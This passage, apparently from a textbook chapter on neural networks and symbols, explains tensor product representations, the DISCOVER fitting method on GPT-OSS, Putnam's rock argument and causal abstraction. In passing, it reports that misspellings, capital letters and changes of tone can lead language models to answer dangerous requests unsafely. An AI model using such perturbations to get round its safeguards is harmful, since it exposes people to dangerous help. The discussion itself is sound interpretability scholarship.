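The energy equals twice the total importance of the broken defaults minus 3, where 3 is the total importance of all the defaults. The state with the lowest energy is therefore the one whose broken defaults have the least total importance, and in that state the bird flies. If we also hold "penguin" at 1, only the two middle rows remain, and in the one with the lower energy the bird does not fly. The extra fact has overturned a conclusion, which cannot happen in standard logic but can in what logicians call a *non-monotonic* logic. The same algebra works for Hopfield networks of any size, so we can translate all their weights into defaults exactly.

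However, the logic matches the states of lowest energy, and the network doesn't always reach them. Suppose we hold only "bird" at 1, and the network starts in the second row. The input to "flies" is 1 − 2 = −1, so that unit stays at −1. The input to "penguin" is −2 × −1 = 2, so that unit stays at 1. The network therefore stays in the state for a penguin that doesn't fly, although the logic implies that the bird flies. An implementationalist can fairly say that the logic describes exactly what the weights encode, but a limitivist can reply that performance falls short of competence even in a network with three units.

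### Symbols hidden in a trained network

We chose the weights of the bird network and labelled its units, but Monner and Reggia (2013), in *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks*, looked for symbols in a network that had learned its task. They were responding to Frank and colleagues, who claimed in 2009 to have trained a network to behave systematically without a symbol system. Monner and Reggia suspected that this network did have one, in its learned activations rather than its wiring. They called such symbols *latent* because an observer can't see them in the network's structure.

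Their own network first receives a description of a scene with two to four objects. Each object has an arbitrary label and one of three shapes, three colours and three sizes. The network then receives a sentence, sound by sound, such as "the blue pyramid is on the green block", and has to identify the objects the sentence refers to. To do this, it must keep track of which properties go with which label. It succeeded on sentences and scenes that were not in its training data.

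A stripped-down version of the network made its method easier to see. The network combined vectors by multiplying them entry by entry, adding them and rearranging their entries. Suppose that a label is (1, −1, 1, −1) and "red" is (1, 1, −1, −1). Multiplying them gives (1, −1, −1, 1), which stores the fact that the labelled object is red. Multiplying that vector by the label again gives back "red", because each entry of the label squared is 1. If the network adds several such products, multiplying the sum by the label gives back "red" mixed with some noise from the other facts. Monner and Reggia report that knowing how this memory works also helped them explain the network's errors.

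Their case against Frank and colleagues is weaker. They had not examined that network's activations, and instead reasoned that the ability to combine parts systematically is largely what defines a symbol system. But if systematic behaviour is enough to make something a symbol system, no systematic network could be a counterexample to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and their third premise becomes true by definition. The claim that a network has latent symbols is informative only if a network could behave the same way without them, as a table of sums can give the same answers as an adding machine without doing any addition.

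In *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, István Berkeley and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden units on 576 logic problems and plotted each unit's activations. One unit's activations fell into three separate bands, averaging 0.03, 0.11 and 0.82, depending on whether the problem contained "or", "if … then" or "not both … and". Every valid argument of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B" produced the same combination of bands across the ten units, and that combination corresponded to almost the same conditions as the textbook rule. The missing condition was that B must be negated in both places or in neither. The training problems never required the network to check this, so it might depart from the rule on other problems. The method of analysis was also designed for hidden units with an unusual, bell-shaped activation function, which this network had, so other networks may not show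 such neat bands.

### Symbols in the problem, not in the procedure

Griffiths and colleagues think that Marr's levels may settle the old dispute over symbols. They place symbolic systems at the level of computational theory and numerical processes at the level of the algorithm. Grammar, logic and programming languages determine which outputs are correct. A network trained on sentences, proofs and code learns to approximate these systems, but its procedure need not contain their rules.

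Griffiths and colleagues point out that networks now do many of the things that once seemed to require symbols. For example, about 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early large language model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. They conclude that such behaviour is no longer good evidence that the human mind uses symbols at the level of the algorithm. This doesn't follow if the networks produce the behaviour by implementing symbols, a possibility that Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge and want researchers to investigate.

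They also report that newer network designs are not enough on their own, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data may still fail to generalise systematically. *Meta-learning*, in which a network is trained on many small learning problems, has worked better. Each problem has a few examples to learn from and new cases to get right, so training favours weights that generalise well from little data. This partly answers Fodor and McLaughlin because it gives a reason why some networks become systematic, though that reason lies in their training, not their architecture. Networks trained this way also reproduced the variety of people's answers, including those that broke the rules, better than purely symbolic models did.

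Eliminativists and limitivists could both accept this proposal, because it leaves the procedure almost entirely open.

### What errors each position predicts

If a network implements a symbol system exactly, its errors should make sense as errors of that system. It might run out of memory for nested clauses, apply a wrong rule, or have a fault like that of the adding machine that stopped carrying. Anything the symbols don't record should make no difference, so if the network can work out who is chasing whom, typing "DOGS" in capitals should not make it get the answer wrong.

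Eliminativists expect errors to depend on how a new input resembles the training examples. For instance, a regular verb that sounds like several irregular ones should produce more errors than one that doesn't, even though the rule treats both the same. Griffiths and colleagues also expect errors to reflect the statistics of the training data, but they expect the outputs as a whole to stay close to those of the symbolic system.

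Limitivists predict that the network will follow the rule when it has enough time, consistent input and stored patterns that overlap little, and that errors will become gradually more common as these conditions worsen. If errors stayed just as common when the conditions improved, that would count against limitivism, at least for that rule.

Large language models provide some evidence against exact implementation. Griffiths and colleagues note that misspellings, capital letters and changes of tone can lead these models to give unsafe answers to dangerous requests. A symbolic rule about dangerous requests should not depend on capital letters. But an implementationalist could reply that the errors arise when the model turns text into symbols, and that the rules applied to those symbols are exact. Researchers can't determine from the final answers whether the rules are approximate or only the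 reading of the text is unreliable. They have to examine the model's intermediate vectors to see whether they contain symbols in a form that rules could use.

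## How a vector can hold a symbolic structure, and how this is tested

A vector can hold a sentence only if it records which words occur and how they are arranged. It isn't obvious how a list of numbers could record both, and the simplest code doesn't.

### The binding problem

The simplest way to encode a sentence as a vector is to give each word a vector and add them up. Many methods for studying neural networks assume that networks do something similar, and these methods work well for finding which concepts are present. For example, researchers found a component of one language model's vectors that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

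Suppose "cats" is (1, 0), "dogs" is (0, 1), and we code a sentence by adding the vectors for its words. Then "cats chase dogs" is (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and "dogs chase cats" is (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1), leaving out "chase", which adds the same vector to both. The two sentences have the same code because addition ignores order. The same happens with 7 − 4 and 4 − 7, and with "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*, the question of how a network, whether a brain or a program, ties each item to its position.

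One solution is to use a separate vector for every combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", so that the two sums differ. But this has the same problem as the phrasebook, on a smaller scale. With 80 nouns and two positions, a network would need 160 unrelated vectors, and what it learned about cats as subjects would not carry over to cats as objects. A symbol is supposed to keep its identity wherever it occurs, but this code has no element that represents cats in both positions.

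### Multiplying words by positions

In 1990, Smolensky proposed a better solution, the *tensor product representation*. It has one vector for each *filler* (an element of the structure, such as "cats") and one for each *role* (a position, such as subject). To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. This operation is the tensor product, written ⊗.

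Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role be (1, −1). To represent cats as the subject, each number in the vector for "cats", (1, 0), is multiplied by each number in the subject role, giving 1 × 1, 1 × 1, 0 × 1 and 0 × 1.

| Pair | Tensor product |
|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| dogs ⊗ object | (0, 0, 1, −1) |
| dogs ⊗ subject | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| cats ⊗ object | (1, −1, 0, 0) |

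Adding the first two rows gives (1, 1, 1, −1) for "cats chase dogs". Adding the last two gives (1, −1, 1, 1) for "dogs chase cats". The sentences now have different codes, although we used only one vector for cats and one for dogs.

We can also get the words back, which is called *unbinding*. To find the subject of (1, 1, 1, −1), we split it into the halves (1, 1) and (1, −1), multiply each half by the subject vector entry by entry, and add up the results. The first half gives 1 + 1 = 2 and the second gives 1 − 1 = 0. We then divide both by 2, the result of multiplying the subject vector by itself in the same way, and get (1, 0), or "cats". The same steps with the object vector give (0, 1), or "dogs".

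This works because the subject and object vectors give 0 when multiplied together, so neither word interferes with the other. More generally, unbinding is exact if the role vectors are *linearly independent*, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If we added a verb role as (1, 0), which is half the sum of the other two, unbinding the subject would return "cats" plus half of "chase". Longer role vectors would solve this, and McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can be very accurate even when the roles are not quite independent.

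A later layer whose weights match the subject vector can unbind the subject in this way, so a network can use the parts despite Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint about sums.

A real network is unlikely to store these products in such a tidy form, so the full formula allows for some rearrangement:

vector = W(filler₁ ⊗ role₁ + filler₂ ⊗ role₂ + …) + b

W is a matrix that mixes and resizes the list of products, and b is a constant vector. Suppose W turns (p, q, r, s) into (p + q, p − q, r + 2s, s) and b adds 5 to each entry. Then "cats chase dogs" becomes (7, 5, 4, 4) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (5, 7, 8, 6). The subjects and objects are not apparent from those numbers, but the structure is still there, and a later layer could easily reverse the transformation.

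### Fitting the formula to a network

Smolensky introduced this code as a way to design networks. In August 2026, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues asked whether ordinary networks learn it through training. Their method, DISCOVER, extends one that McCoy, Linzen and others used on smaller networks in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018).

Their simplest case is a network that reverses lists of up to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the list into a vector of 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, receives only this vector and must produce the reversed list. The vector must therefore contain both the letters and their order. DISCOVER searches in four steps for how the vector encodes them.

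1. Propose fillers and roles. The fillers here are the letters, and the roles are some scheme for describing their positions.
2. Fit the formula. A program adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the encoder's.
3. Put the formula's vector in place of the encoder's, for lists that were not used in the fitting.
4. Count how often the decoder still gives the whole correct answer.

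The researchers tried five schemes for the roles. For the list Q M Z C, they assign the letter M the following roles.

| Scheme | Role of M |
|---|---|
| Left-to-right | second |
| Right-to-left | third from last |
| Two-way | one letter before it, two after it |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z |
| Bag of words | present |

With two-way positions, the decoder gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time for each of ten trained copies of the network, or at most one mistake per copy in 5,000 test lists. Right-to-left positions did nearly as well. Left-to-right positions and the bag of words, which ignores order, did badly.

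The failures show that the formula can't fit just anything. With left-to-right roles, changing the first letter from Q to V must change the vector by the same amount in every list, whether the list is Q M Z or Q S. But a reversing network has to output that first letter third in one case and second in the other, so storing it differently in the two lists would be useful. The number of roles doesn't explain the results either. The neighbours scheme, which resembles the three-sound code of the 1986 past-tense network, did worse than two-way positions even though it has 729 roles and two-way positions have 21.

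Two-way positions also worked for networks that copied lists or interleaved letters from both ends, across four designs. The average was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% in the other. The method finds less structure when the task requires less. When the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, which made the original order irrelevant, the bag of words became a fairly good fit.

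### From lists of letters to a language model

The most detailed test used GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI language model with public weights, on six tasks. The tasks were short arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 * 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of a few lines of Python, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense, and as questions.

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and computes a vector for each token at every layer, rather than one vector for the whole input. McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for every token in the problem itself, in all 25 layers, and left only those for the fixed instructions and worked examples unchanged. In the scheme that worked best, each token's vector holds that token and every earlier one, with roles that depend on the task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second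 letter in the list x".

GPT-OSS did almost as well with these substitutes as with its own vectors. The largest average drop on any task was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector held only its own token did worse, which suggests that the model's vectors combine information from several words.

This result is impressive, but the score counts correct answers, not answers that match the model's own. GPT-OSS solved 76% of the syllogisms, and a substitute that also solved about 76% might have failed on different ones. If the formula described the vectors exactly, it should reproduce the model's mistakes too.

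The formula also has many fitted numbers. Each filler vector has 100 numbers, each role vector has 50 and each vector in GPT-OSS has 2,880, so W alone contains about 14 million fitted numbers per layer. The passive task also uses 1,130 roles, and the Python task uses 3,771. A formula this flexible could fit the network's vectors for reasons that have little to do with symbols, so the case for symbols depends heavily on two further tests.

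### Editing one word at a time

If a vector is a sum of bound pairs, we should be able to take out one pair and put in another. To change the subject of "cats chase dogs" from cats to dogs, we subtract cats ⊗ subject and add dogs ⊗ subject:

(1, 1, 1, −1) − (1, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 1) = (0, 0, 2, 0)

This is exactly the code for "dogs chase dogs". Changing one word changed all four numbers, so the edit doesn't rely on any single unit representing the subject. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues introduced edits of this kind in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019).

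In the 2026 experiments on GPT-OSS, the researchers edited the model's own vectors by adding and subtracting pairs taken from the fitted formula. They tested 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and on average the model answered as if it had read the edited input in 90.3% of cases. For example, they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 * −4 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits like this worked 97.8% of the time.

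Other edits moved a word instead of replacing it. After GPT-OSS processed "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers would rebind "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model would continue as if the economists were polite. Moving an adjective this way worked 98% of the time in the present-tense task. Moving a whole relative clause worked 95.8% of the time, even though the move sometimes required a verb to change from singular to plural.

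Editing the vector of a word's own token was usually enough to replace the word. When the researchers moved a word, success fell substantially unless they also edited the vectors of later tokens. GPT-OSS thus seems to store a word's identity mostly in the vector of its own token, and its relations to other words across the vectors of many tokens.

An edit meant to move an adjective from object to subject might only move it from eighth position to fifth. McCoy and colleagues checked this with pairs of edits that change word order in the same way but grammar in different ways. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" so that it describes the librarian takes it from fifth position to eighth. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same change of position leaves it in a different grammatical role. If only position mattered,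 the edit made for one sentence should work on the other.

In the present-tense task, each edit always worked on its own sentence and never on the other. Mismatched edits did work, though, in 39% of cases with relative clauses and in 61% with the adjective moving backwards. Grammatical roles describe these vectors better than places do, but the vectors probably reflect both.

The edits show that the pairs affect what the model does, whereas a good fit alone might reflect a pattern that the model doesn't use. But the edits don't show that "cats as subject" and "cats as object" have anything in common. A network with 160 unrelated vectors would pass the same test, because we could subtract its vector for "cats as subject" and add its vector for "dogs as subject" even if it had no separate representation of roles and fillers.

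### Combinations the formula has not seen

To rule out an unrelated vector for each combination, the researchers left some combinations out when fitting the formula. For the letter networks, they removed every list with C in third place, and did the same for some other combinations. The fit still produced a vector for C from lists with C in other places, and a vector for third place from lists with other letters there. Multiplying the two should give the right result for C in third place if the network binds letters to places systematically, but not if each combination has an unrelated vector, because the missing one then couldn't be worked out from the others.

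They first tested DISCOVER on two networks whose codes they knew. One used tensor products, and the other had a random vector for every combination of letter and place. DISCOVER matched both networks well on the combinations used to fit the formula, even though the second network had no systematic code. On combinations left out of the fitting, it succeeded for the tensor product network and failed completely for the other.

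The formula can fit a random code by acting as a lookup table that stores a separate vector for each filler-role pair. Suppose the fillers are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the roles are also (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then the tensor product of each pair has a single 1, in a different entry for each pair, and W can map that entry to any vector. The researchers therefore added a penalty during fitting that discourages filler and role vectors from using more dimensions than necessary.

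They compared the results with a demanding chance baseline, which assumes that a formula can correctly place every letter except those in unseen combinations. If a list has two unseen combinations, two letters remain for two gaps, and a guess will be right half the time. With three, a guess will be right one time in six.

Nearly all the letter networks scored clearly above chance, as did five of the six GPT-OSS tasks. Those five tasks scored between 94% and 100% in the runs used to choose the strength of the penalty, which had two unseen combinations. The sixth task, arithmetic, scored 43% with the penalty, which is below chance, and 8% without it.

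So for arithmetic there is no good evidence that GPT-OSS binds numbers to positions systematically, even though the formula fitted well and the edits worked. The network may store "3 as the first number" and "3 as the second number" in unrelated ways, or the test may have missed systematic binding that is there. There are only ten digits, and the researchers hid three of them from each position, so the formula had few examples to learn from and could easily memorise each pair. Results from three other language models make a fault in the test more plausible, because they show how much the method can depend on the penalty. For each model, using the same vectors, accuracy on unseen combinations was 0% without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it.

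This test concerns the network's vectors, not its ability to handle new combinations. The researchers fitted the formula without examples of C in third place, but the network's training data included many of them. Networks often do badly on new combinations. In a 2020 experiment by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop systematic vectors only for the combinations in its training data. Such a network would not meet Fodor and McLaughlin's demand, because it would have the right kind of code but would not behave systematically.

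### When the copy works better than the original

In a language model, the vector for a full stop contains much of the sentence before it. The researchers trained separate decoders to reproduce the sentence word for word from this vector. For complex sentences, a decoder reading GPT-OSS's middle layer was right 71% of the time. Given the formula's imitation of the vector, the same decoder was right 96% of the time. This seems paradoxical, because the decoder had trained only on real vectors.

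McCoy and colleagues take this as support for limitivism, the view that networks only approximate symbol systems. On their reading, the real vector is a tensor product plus some noise. The decoder learns to rely on the tensor product, and the noise sometimes causes errors. The formula reproduces the tensor product without the noise, so the decoder makes fewer errors.

This seems right, since the decoder could hardly do so well on the imitations unless it had learned to use something they share with the real vectors. But the gap has at least two other possible interpretations.

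One possible explanation is that the real vector has lost information. The formula builds its vector from every word and position in the sentence. If GPT-OSS has lost some of the information about an adjective by the time it reaches the full stop, the formula's vector will still contain it. The decoder would then do better because it had more information, rather than the same information in a clearer form.

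The other possibility is that the "noise" is useful for something else. The model has to predict what comes next, so the vector for a full stop may also record the topic, the tone or how surprising the sentence was. None of this helps a decoder that only has to repeat the words, and the fitting process removes whatever it can't predict from words and positions. The researchers think that departures from exact symbols may help networks deal with the fuzzier aspects of language. If so, calling the formula's vector an idealised version of the real one is misleading, because it would be less useful for predicting what comes next. One test would be to have GPT-OSS continue a text using the formula's vector in place of the real one and measure how much worse its predictions became.

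For the full-stop vectors, two-way positions fitted much better than grammatical roles, even when the researchers trained the decoder to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence. But in the tasks with GPT-OSS, grammatical roles fitted slightly better. The best symbolic description can therefore depend on which vectors we look at and what the model is doing with them.

### What a good fit leaves open

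DISCOVER can test a scheme of roles, but somebody has to propose the scheme first. This was easy for sums and short sentences built from templates, where we already know the relevant positions, but it would be much harder for ordinary conversation. In the 2019 work by Soulos and others, the program learned the roles by itself, but somebody then has to work out what they mean.

A good fit also doesn't show which roles a network uses. Two-way positions include all the information in left-to-right positions, so the two-way formula would fit perfectly even if the network used only left-to-right positions. To find the scheme the network uses, researchers would have to remove roles until the fit got worse. McCoy and colleagues did not attempt this, as they wanted to know whether networks use any code of this type.

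A good fit with DISCOVER is also evidence only for the family of codes that bind by multiplying and combine by adding, not for tensor products in particular. Monner and Reggia's network, for example, bound a label to a property by multiplying their vectors entry by entry. The tensor product multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, so it includes all of those products, and W can select them and discard the rest. W can also produce the other main codes in the family from the tensor product.

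Nearly all of this evidence comes from one group. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) argues that fillers and roles also explain why several other interpretability methods work, but McCoy is one of its two authors. As of early October 2026, nobody else seems to have published an attempt to repeat or refute the results. Repeating them would take a lot of computing, since the experiments on GPT-OSS took over 3,000 hours on high-end graphics chips.

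The method's largest gap is that it doesn't explain how GPT-OSS produces vectors with this structure or how the model then uses them. The paper doesn't claim that the model ever computes a tensor product. In the arithmetic task, the formula adds a separate contribution for each number and has no term for the product of two numbers. When GPT-OSS gives the right answer to 7 + −6 * 3 from the formula's vectors, it must do the multiplication itself, in later processing that the formula doesn't cover. That processing might follow the schoolbook procedure or look up the product of −6 and 3 in something like a table, and the formula would fit the vectors equally well in either case.

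## When a network counts as carrying out an algorithm

To say whether GPT-OSS multiplies by the schoolbook procedure or looks products up, we first need to know what it takes for any physical thing to carry out a procedure. On the simplest answer, the *simple mapping view*, a system runs a program if we can pair the system's states with the program's states so that whenever the program moves from one state to the next, the system moves between the corresponding states. This view counts far too many systems as running a given program.

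### A rock that runs every program

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary rock runs every finite-state automaton, an argument set out in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996). A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example automaton switches back and forth between two states, A and B.

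Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B, A, B, A, and we watch a rock for seven minutes. Outside radiation and gravity keep changing the rock slightly, so its total physical state is never the same twice. If we pair every state it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes with A, and every state in the other three minutes with B, the rock goes through the sequence the program requires. With a different pairing, it would run a different program. Shagrir recounts that John Searle similarly claimed the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor.

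Putnam was arguing against the theory that having a mind consists in running the right program. If that theory were true, the rock would have a mind too. His argument is also a problem for any claim about what a neural network computes. If the simple mapping view is right, "it checks whether two inputs are equal" is true of every network and every rock.

Chalmers objected that the pairing covers only what happened to the rock on one occasion. The step from A to B has to be reliable, but a passing cloud at 12:03 might have sent the rock into a state that the pairing doesn't cover. The pairing must also cover transitions that never came up. If D follows C in the program, the system must be one that would have gone into D if it had been in C. Chalmers did not object that the paired states were unnatural jumbles, because he saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could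 rule such pairings out.

Chalmers then showed that a system can meet both demands if it contains a clock, which steps through a fixed sequence whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we pair the clock's steps with A, B, A, B. With the dial at 2, we pair them with C, D, C, D. Even if the dial stays at 1, the system would reliably have gone from C to D if the dial had been at 2. Chalmers thought most physical systems contain something like a clock and a dial, so his first answer was not enough for programs that take no input and have undivided states.

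He eventually answered this by favoring automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the program specifies. The adding machine's carry is one such component. We can break it and leave the rest of the machine intact, but nothing in the rock corresponds to the carry in this way.

Bishop replied in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that over a finite time every open system implements a program's trace, the series of states the program passes through on one run. That may matter for whether a system is conscious during that run. It matters much less for explaining a network, because people who ask what procedure a network uses usually want to know what it would do with other inputs.

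### Causal models and interventions

Geiger and colleagues use *causal models* to make the idea of matching causes precise. A causal model is a list of variables, each with its possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the values of other variables. Both a neural network and an algorithm can be written as a causal model. In the network, the variables are the inputs and activations, and the mechanisms are the weighted sums and ReLUs.

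The example algorithm has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. The variable B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 if they differ. B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal, which happens when both pairs match or neither does. Psychologists have used this task since the 1980s to test abstract thought, because it requires judging whether two relations are the same. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do it with some help from symbols, but pigeons have not managed it.

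An *intervention* replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value. If we set B₂ to 1, it stays at 1 whatever A₃ and A₄ are, and C changes accordingly.

An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if intervening on the network has the same effect, once translated, as the matching intervention on the algorithm. In symbols, for every intervention i that the translation covers:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

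L is the low-level model (the network) and H is the high-level one (the algorithm). Lᵢ is the network after intervention i, and Run gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. The function τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The left side is the result of intervening on the network, running it and translating the final values. The right side is the result of making the matching intervention on the algorithm and running that.

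Choosing an input is also an intervention on the input variables, so the formula already requires the right outputs. Interventions on hidden variables add a requirement beyond that.

### Three equality checks in a network

Geiger and colleagues give a network with hand-set weights that satisfies the formula. Its first hidden layer contains two copies of the two-unit equality detector. Units h₁ and h₂ compare x₁ with x₂ as before, and h₃ and h₄ compare x₃ with x₄ in the same way, so each pair of units adds up to the gap between its inputs. The next layer compares the two gaps and also passes each one on:

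k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

The output is y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄), and the network answers "yes" if y is 0.

| Input | h₁ to h₄ | k₁ to k₄ | Sum before the last ReLU | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |
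| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |

The last two output weights may be printed as 0.99, but the circuit works only if they are −0.99. With 0.99, the second input would give 1.98 and the answer "no", although neither pair matches. The network would then answer "yes" only when both pairs match, which is a different algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version of the network, whose formula also subtracts these two terms.

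The alignment map is simple. It pairs each network input with the algorithm input of the same number. B₁ is 1 when h₁ equals h₂, B₂ is 1 when h₃ equals h₄, and C is 1 when y is 0. The map leaves out units k₁ to k₄ because the algorithm has no variable for that stage.

### Swapping activity between two runs

We can test whether h₁ and h₂ play the role of B₁ by running the network on one input, the *base*, and replacing the activations of those two units with the ones they have on another input, the *source*. Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*, or activation patching.

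With (1, 0, 0, 1) as the base and (0, 0, 1, 1) as the source, the algorithm's B₁ is 0 for the base and 1 for the source, and B₂ is 0 for the base. Putting the source's B₁ into the base gives 1 and 0, which disagree, so the algorithm predicts "no". Making the same swap in the network changes h₁ and h₂ from 1 and 0 to 0 and 0, while h₃ and h₄ stay at 0 and 1. The next layer becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "no". This matches the algorithm's prediction, although the network answers "yes" to both original inputs.

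This swap can also rule out an algorithm that always gives the right answers. Suppose an algorithm compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, then checks whether the two results agree. It is right on all 16 possible inputs of 0s and 1s, because the results agree exactly when the number of 1s is even, which is also when both pairs match or neither does. If h₁ and h₂ stood for its first comparison, the swap would leave the answer at "yes", because x₁ and x₃ differ in both the base and the source. The network answers "no" instead. No other part of the first hidden layer can hold that comparison either, because (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both leave all four units at 0, and x₁ equals x₃ in only one of them.

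*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. We can calculate it for this network without running anything. There are 16 bases, 16 sources and two places to swap, which makes 512 swaps. After any of them, each pair's gap is still 0 or 1, and y is 0 if the two gaps are equal and 0.01 if they differ. Those are the algorithm's answers in every case, so the accuracy is 100%.

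A lower score should be compared with a baseline. In half of the 512 swaps, the source and the base have the same value for the variable, so the algorithm predicts no change. Two units that had no influence on the output would therefore score 50%.

### Where the exact match stops

The match is exact for inputs of 0 and 1, but the network will also accept other numbers. The following calculation shows where the rule then fails. Let d be the gap in the first pair and e the gap in the second, and suppose that d is the larger. The sum before the last ReLU is:

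(d − e) − 0.99(d + e) = 0.01d − 1.99e

If both pairs differ, the algorithm answers "yes", so this sum should not be positive. But it is positive whenever d is more than 199 times e, so the network treats a very small difference as zero when the other difference is large. For the input (1, 0, 0.004, 0), the sum is 0.01 − 0.00796 = 0.00204, and the network wrongly answers "no".

Moving the two weights closer to −1 raises the limit but doesn't remove it. At −0.999, the network fails only when the larger gap is more than 1,999 times the smaller one. At exactly −1, the sum can never be positive, so the network outputs "yes" for every input.

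This doesn't refute the claim of Geiger and colleagues, whose algorithm takes only 0 and 1 as inputs, but the claim has to include that restriction. A similar restriction applies to the hidden units. If we overwrite h₁ with 300 while the network processes (1, 0, 0, 1), it outputs "no", although the first pair still counts as different and the algorithm predicts "yes". No input of 0s and 1s sets h₁ to 300. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by using only activations that some actual input produces.

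### When no single unit carries the variable

In the hand-built network, we know where to find each variable. In a trained network, where a variable usually involves many units at once, a swap of single units can miss an algorithm that is there. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂":

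h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for (1, 1) and at most 1.28 for the other three pairs of 0s and 1s, so the output is correct for all four pairs. The algorithm we want to test has one variable that holds the first input, another that holds the second, and an output that is "yes" if both are 1.

Suppose h₁ stands for the first variable. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the swap should produce "yes", because both variables are then 1. In the network, h₁ changes from −0.34 to 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "no" and the test fails.

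The test failed because we swapped a single unit, and the network stores x₁ along a direction in activation space that combines both units. If we plot h₁ and h₂ as a point on a graph, the weights have rotated the inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the axes back gives 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, which equals x₁, and 0.94h₂ − 0.34h₁, which equals x₂ (apart from rounding). If we swap the first of these combinations instead of a unit, the base (0, 1) becomes (1, 1) on the new axes. Converting back to the original axes gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "yes".

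*Distributed alignment search* finds such directions automatically. It starts from a random rotation of a layer's activations. For many pairs of base and source, it rotates both vectors, copies some of the source's coordinates into the base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the network's answer with the algorithm's and adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, so that they agree more often.

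The researcher still has to decide how many coordinates each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this choice with a mask that the program learns together with the rotation, and applies the method to the language model Alpaca. Every version requires someone to propose the algorithm before the search can start, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies the method as "what-then-where".

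Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the search to a small network that had learned the task with two pairs from examples. They found a rotation with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy for the two equality checks. A search restricted to whole units found no such match. The trained network therefore seems to have learned much the same algorithm as the hand-built one, though with its variables represented along directions that don't line up with individual units.

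The researchers also got 100% in a second experiment, where they trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, as with "dog" and "mammal". The search found a part of the activation space that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word implies the second", but that part could be split into a representation of one word and a representation of the other. Swapping both words at once also swaps whatever follows from them, so the test gives the same result whether or not the model has already worked out the relation. In the network for the equality task, the researchers could not split the variables for "same" and "different" into representations of the items being compared, which makes it a much better example of a trained network carrying out a symbolic algorithm.

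### What makes a summary legitimate

These examples suggest four conditions for summarising a network's activity as an algorithm.

1. The summary includes an alignment map, which says what part of the activation space stands for each variable.
2. Changing one variable's part, and leaving the others alone, changes the output as the algorithm predicts.
3. The summary states the inputs and activations it covers, such as inputs of 0 and 1.
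4. The same map works for inputs that played no role in finding it.

The fourth condition matters because distributed alignment search adjusts its map to pass the test. Geiger and colleagues compare the problem to a child who can do the task with shapes and faces. If she uses the algorithm with three checks and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also be able to do it with shapes and arrows. If she can't, her idea of "same" covers only some kinds of sameness.

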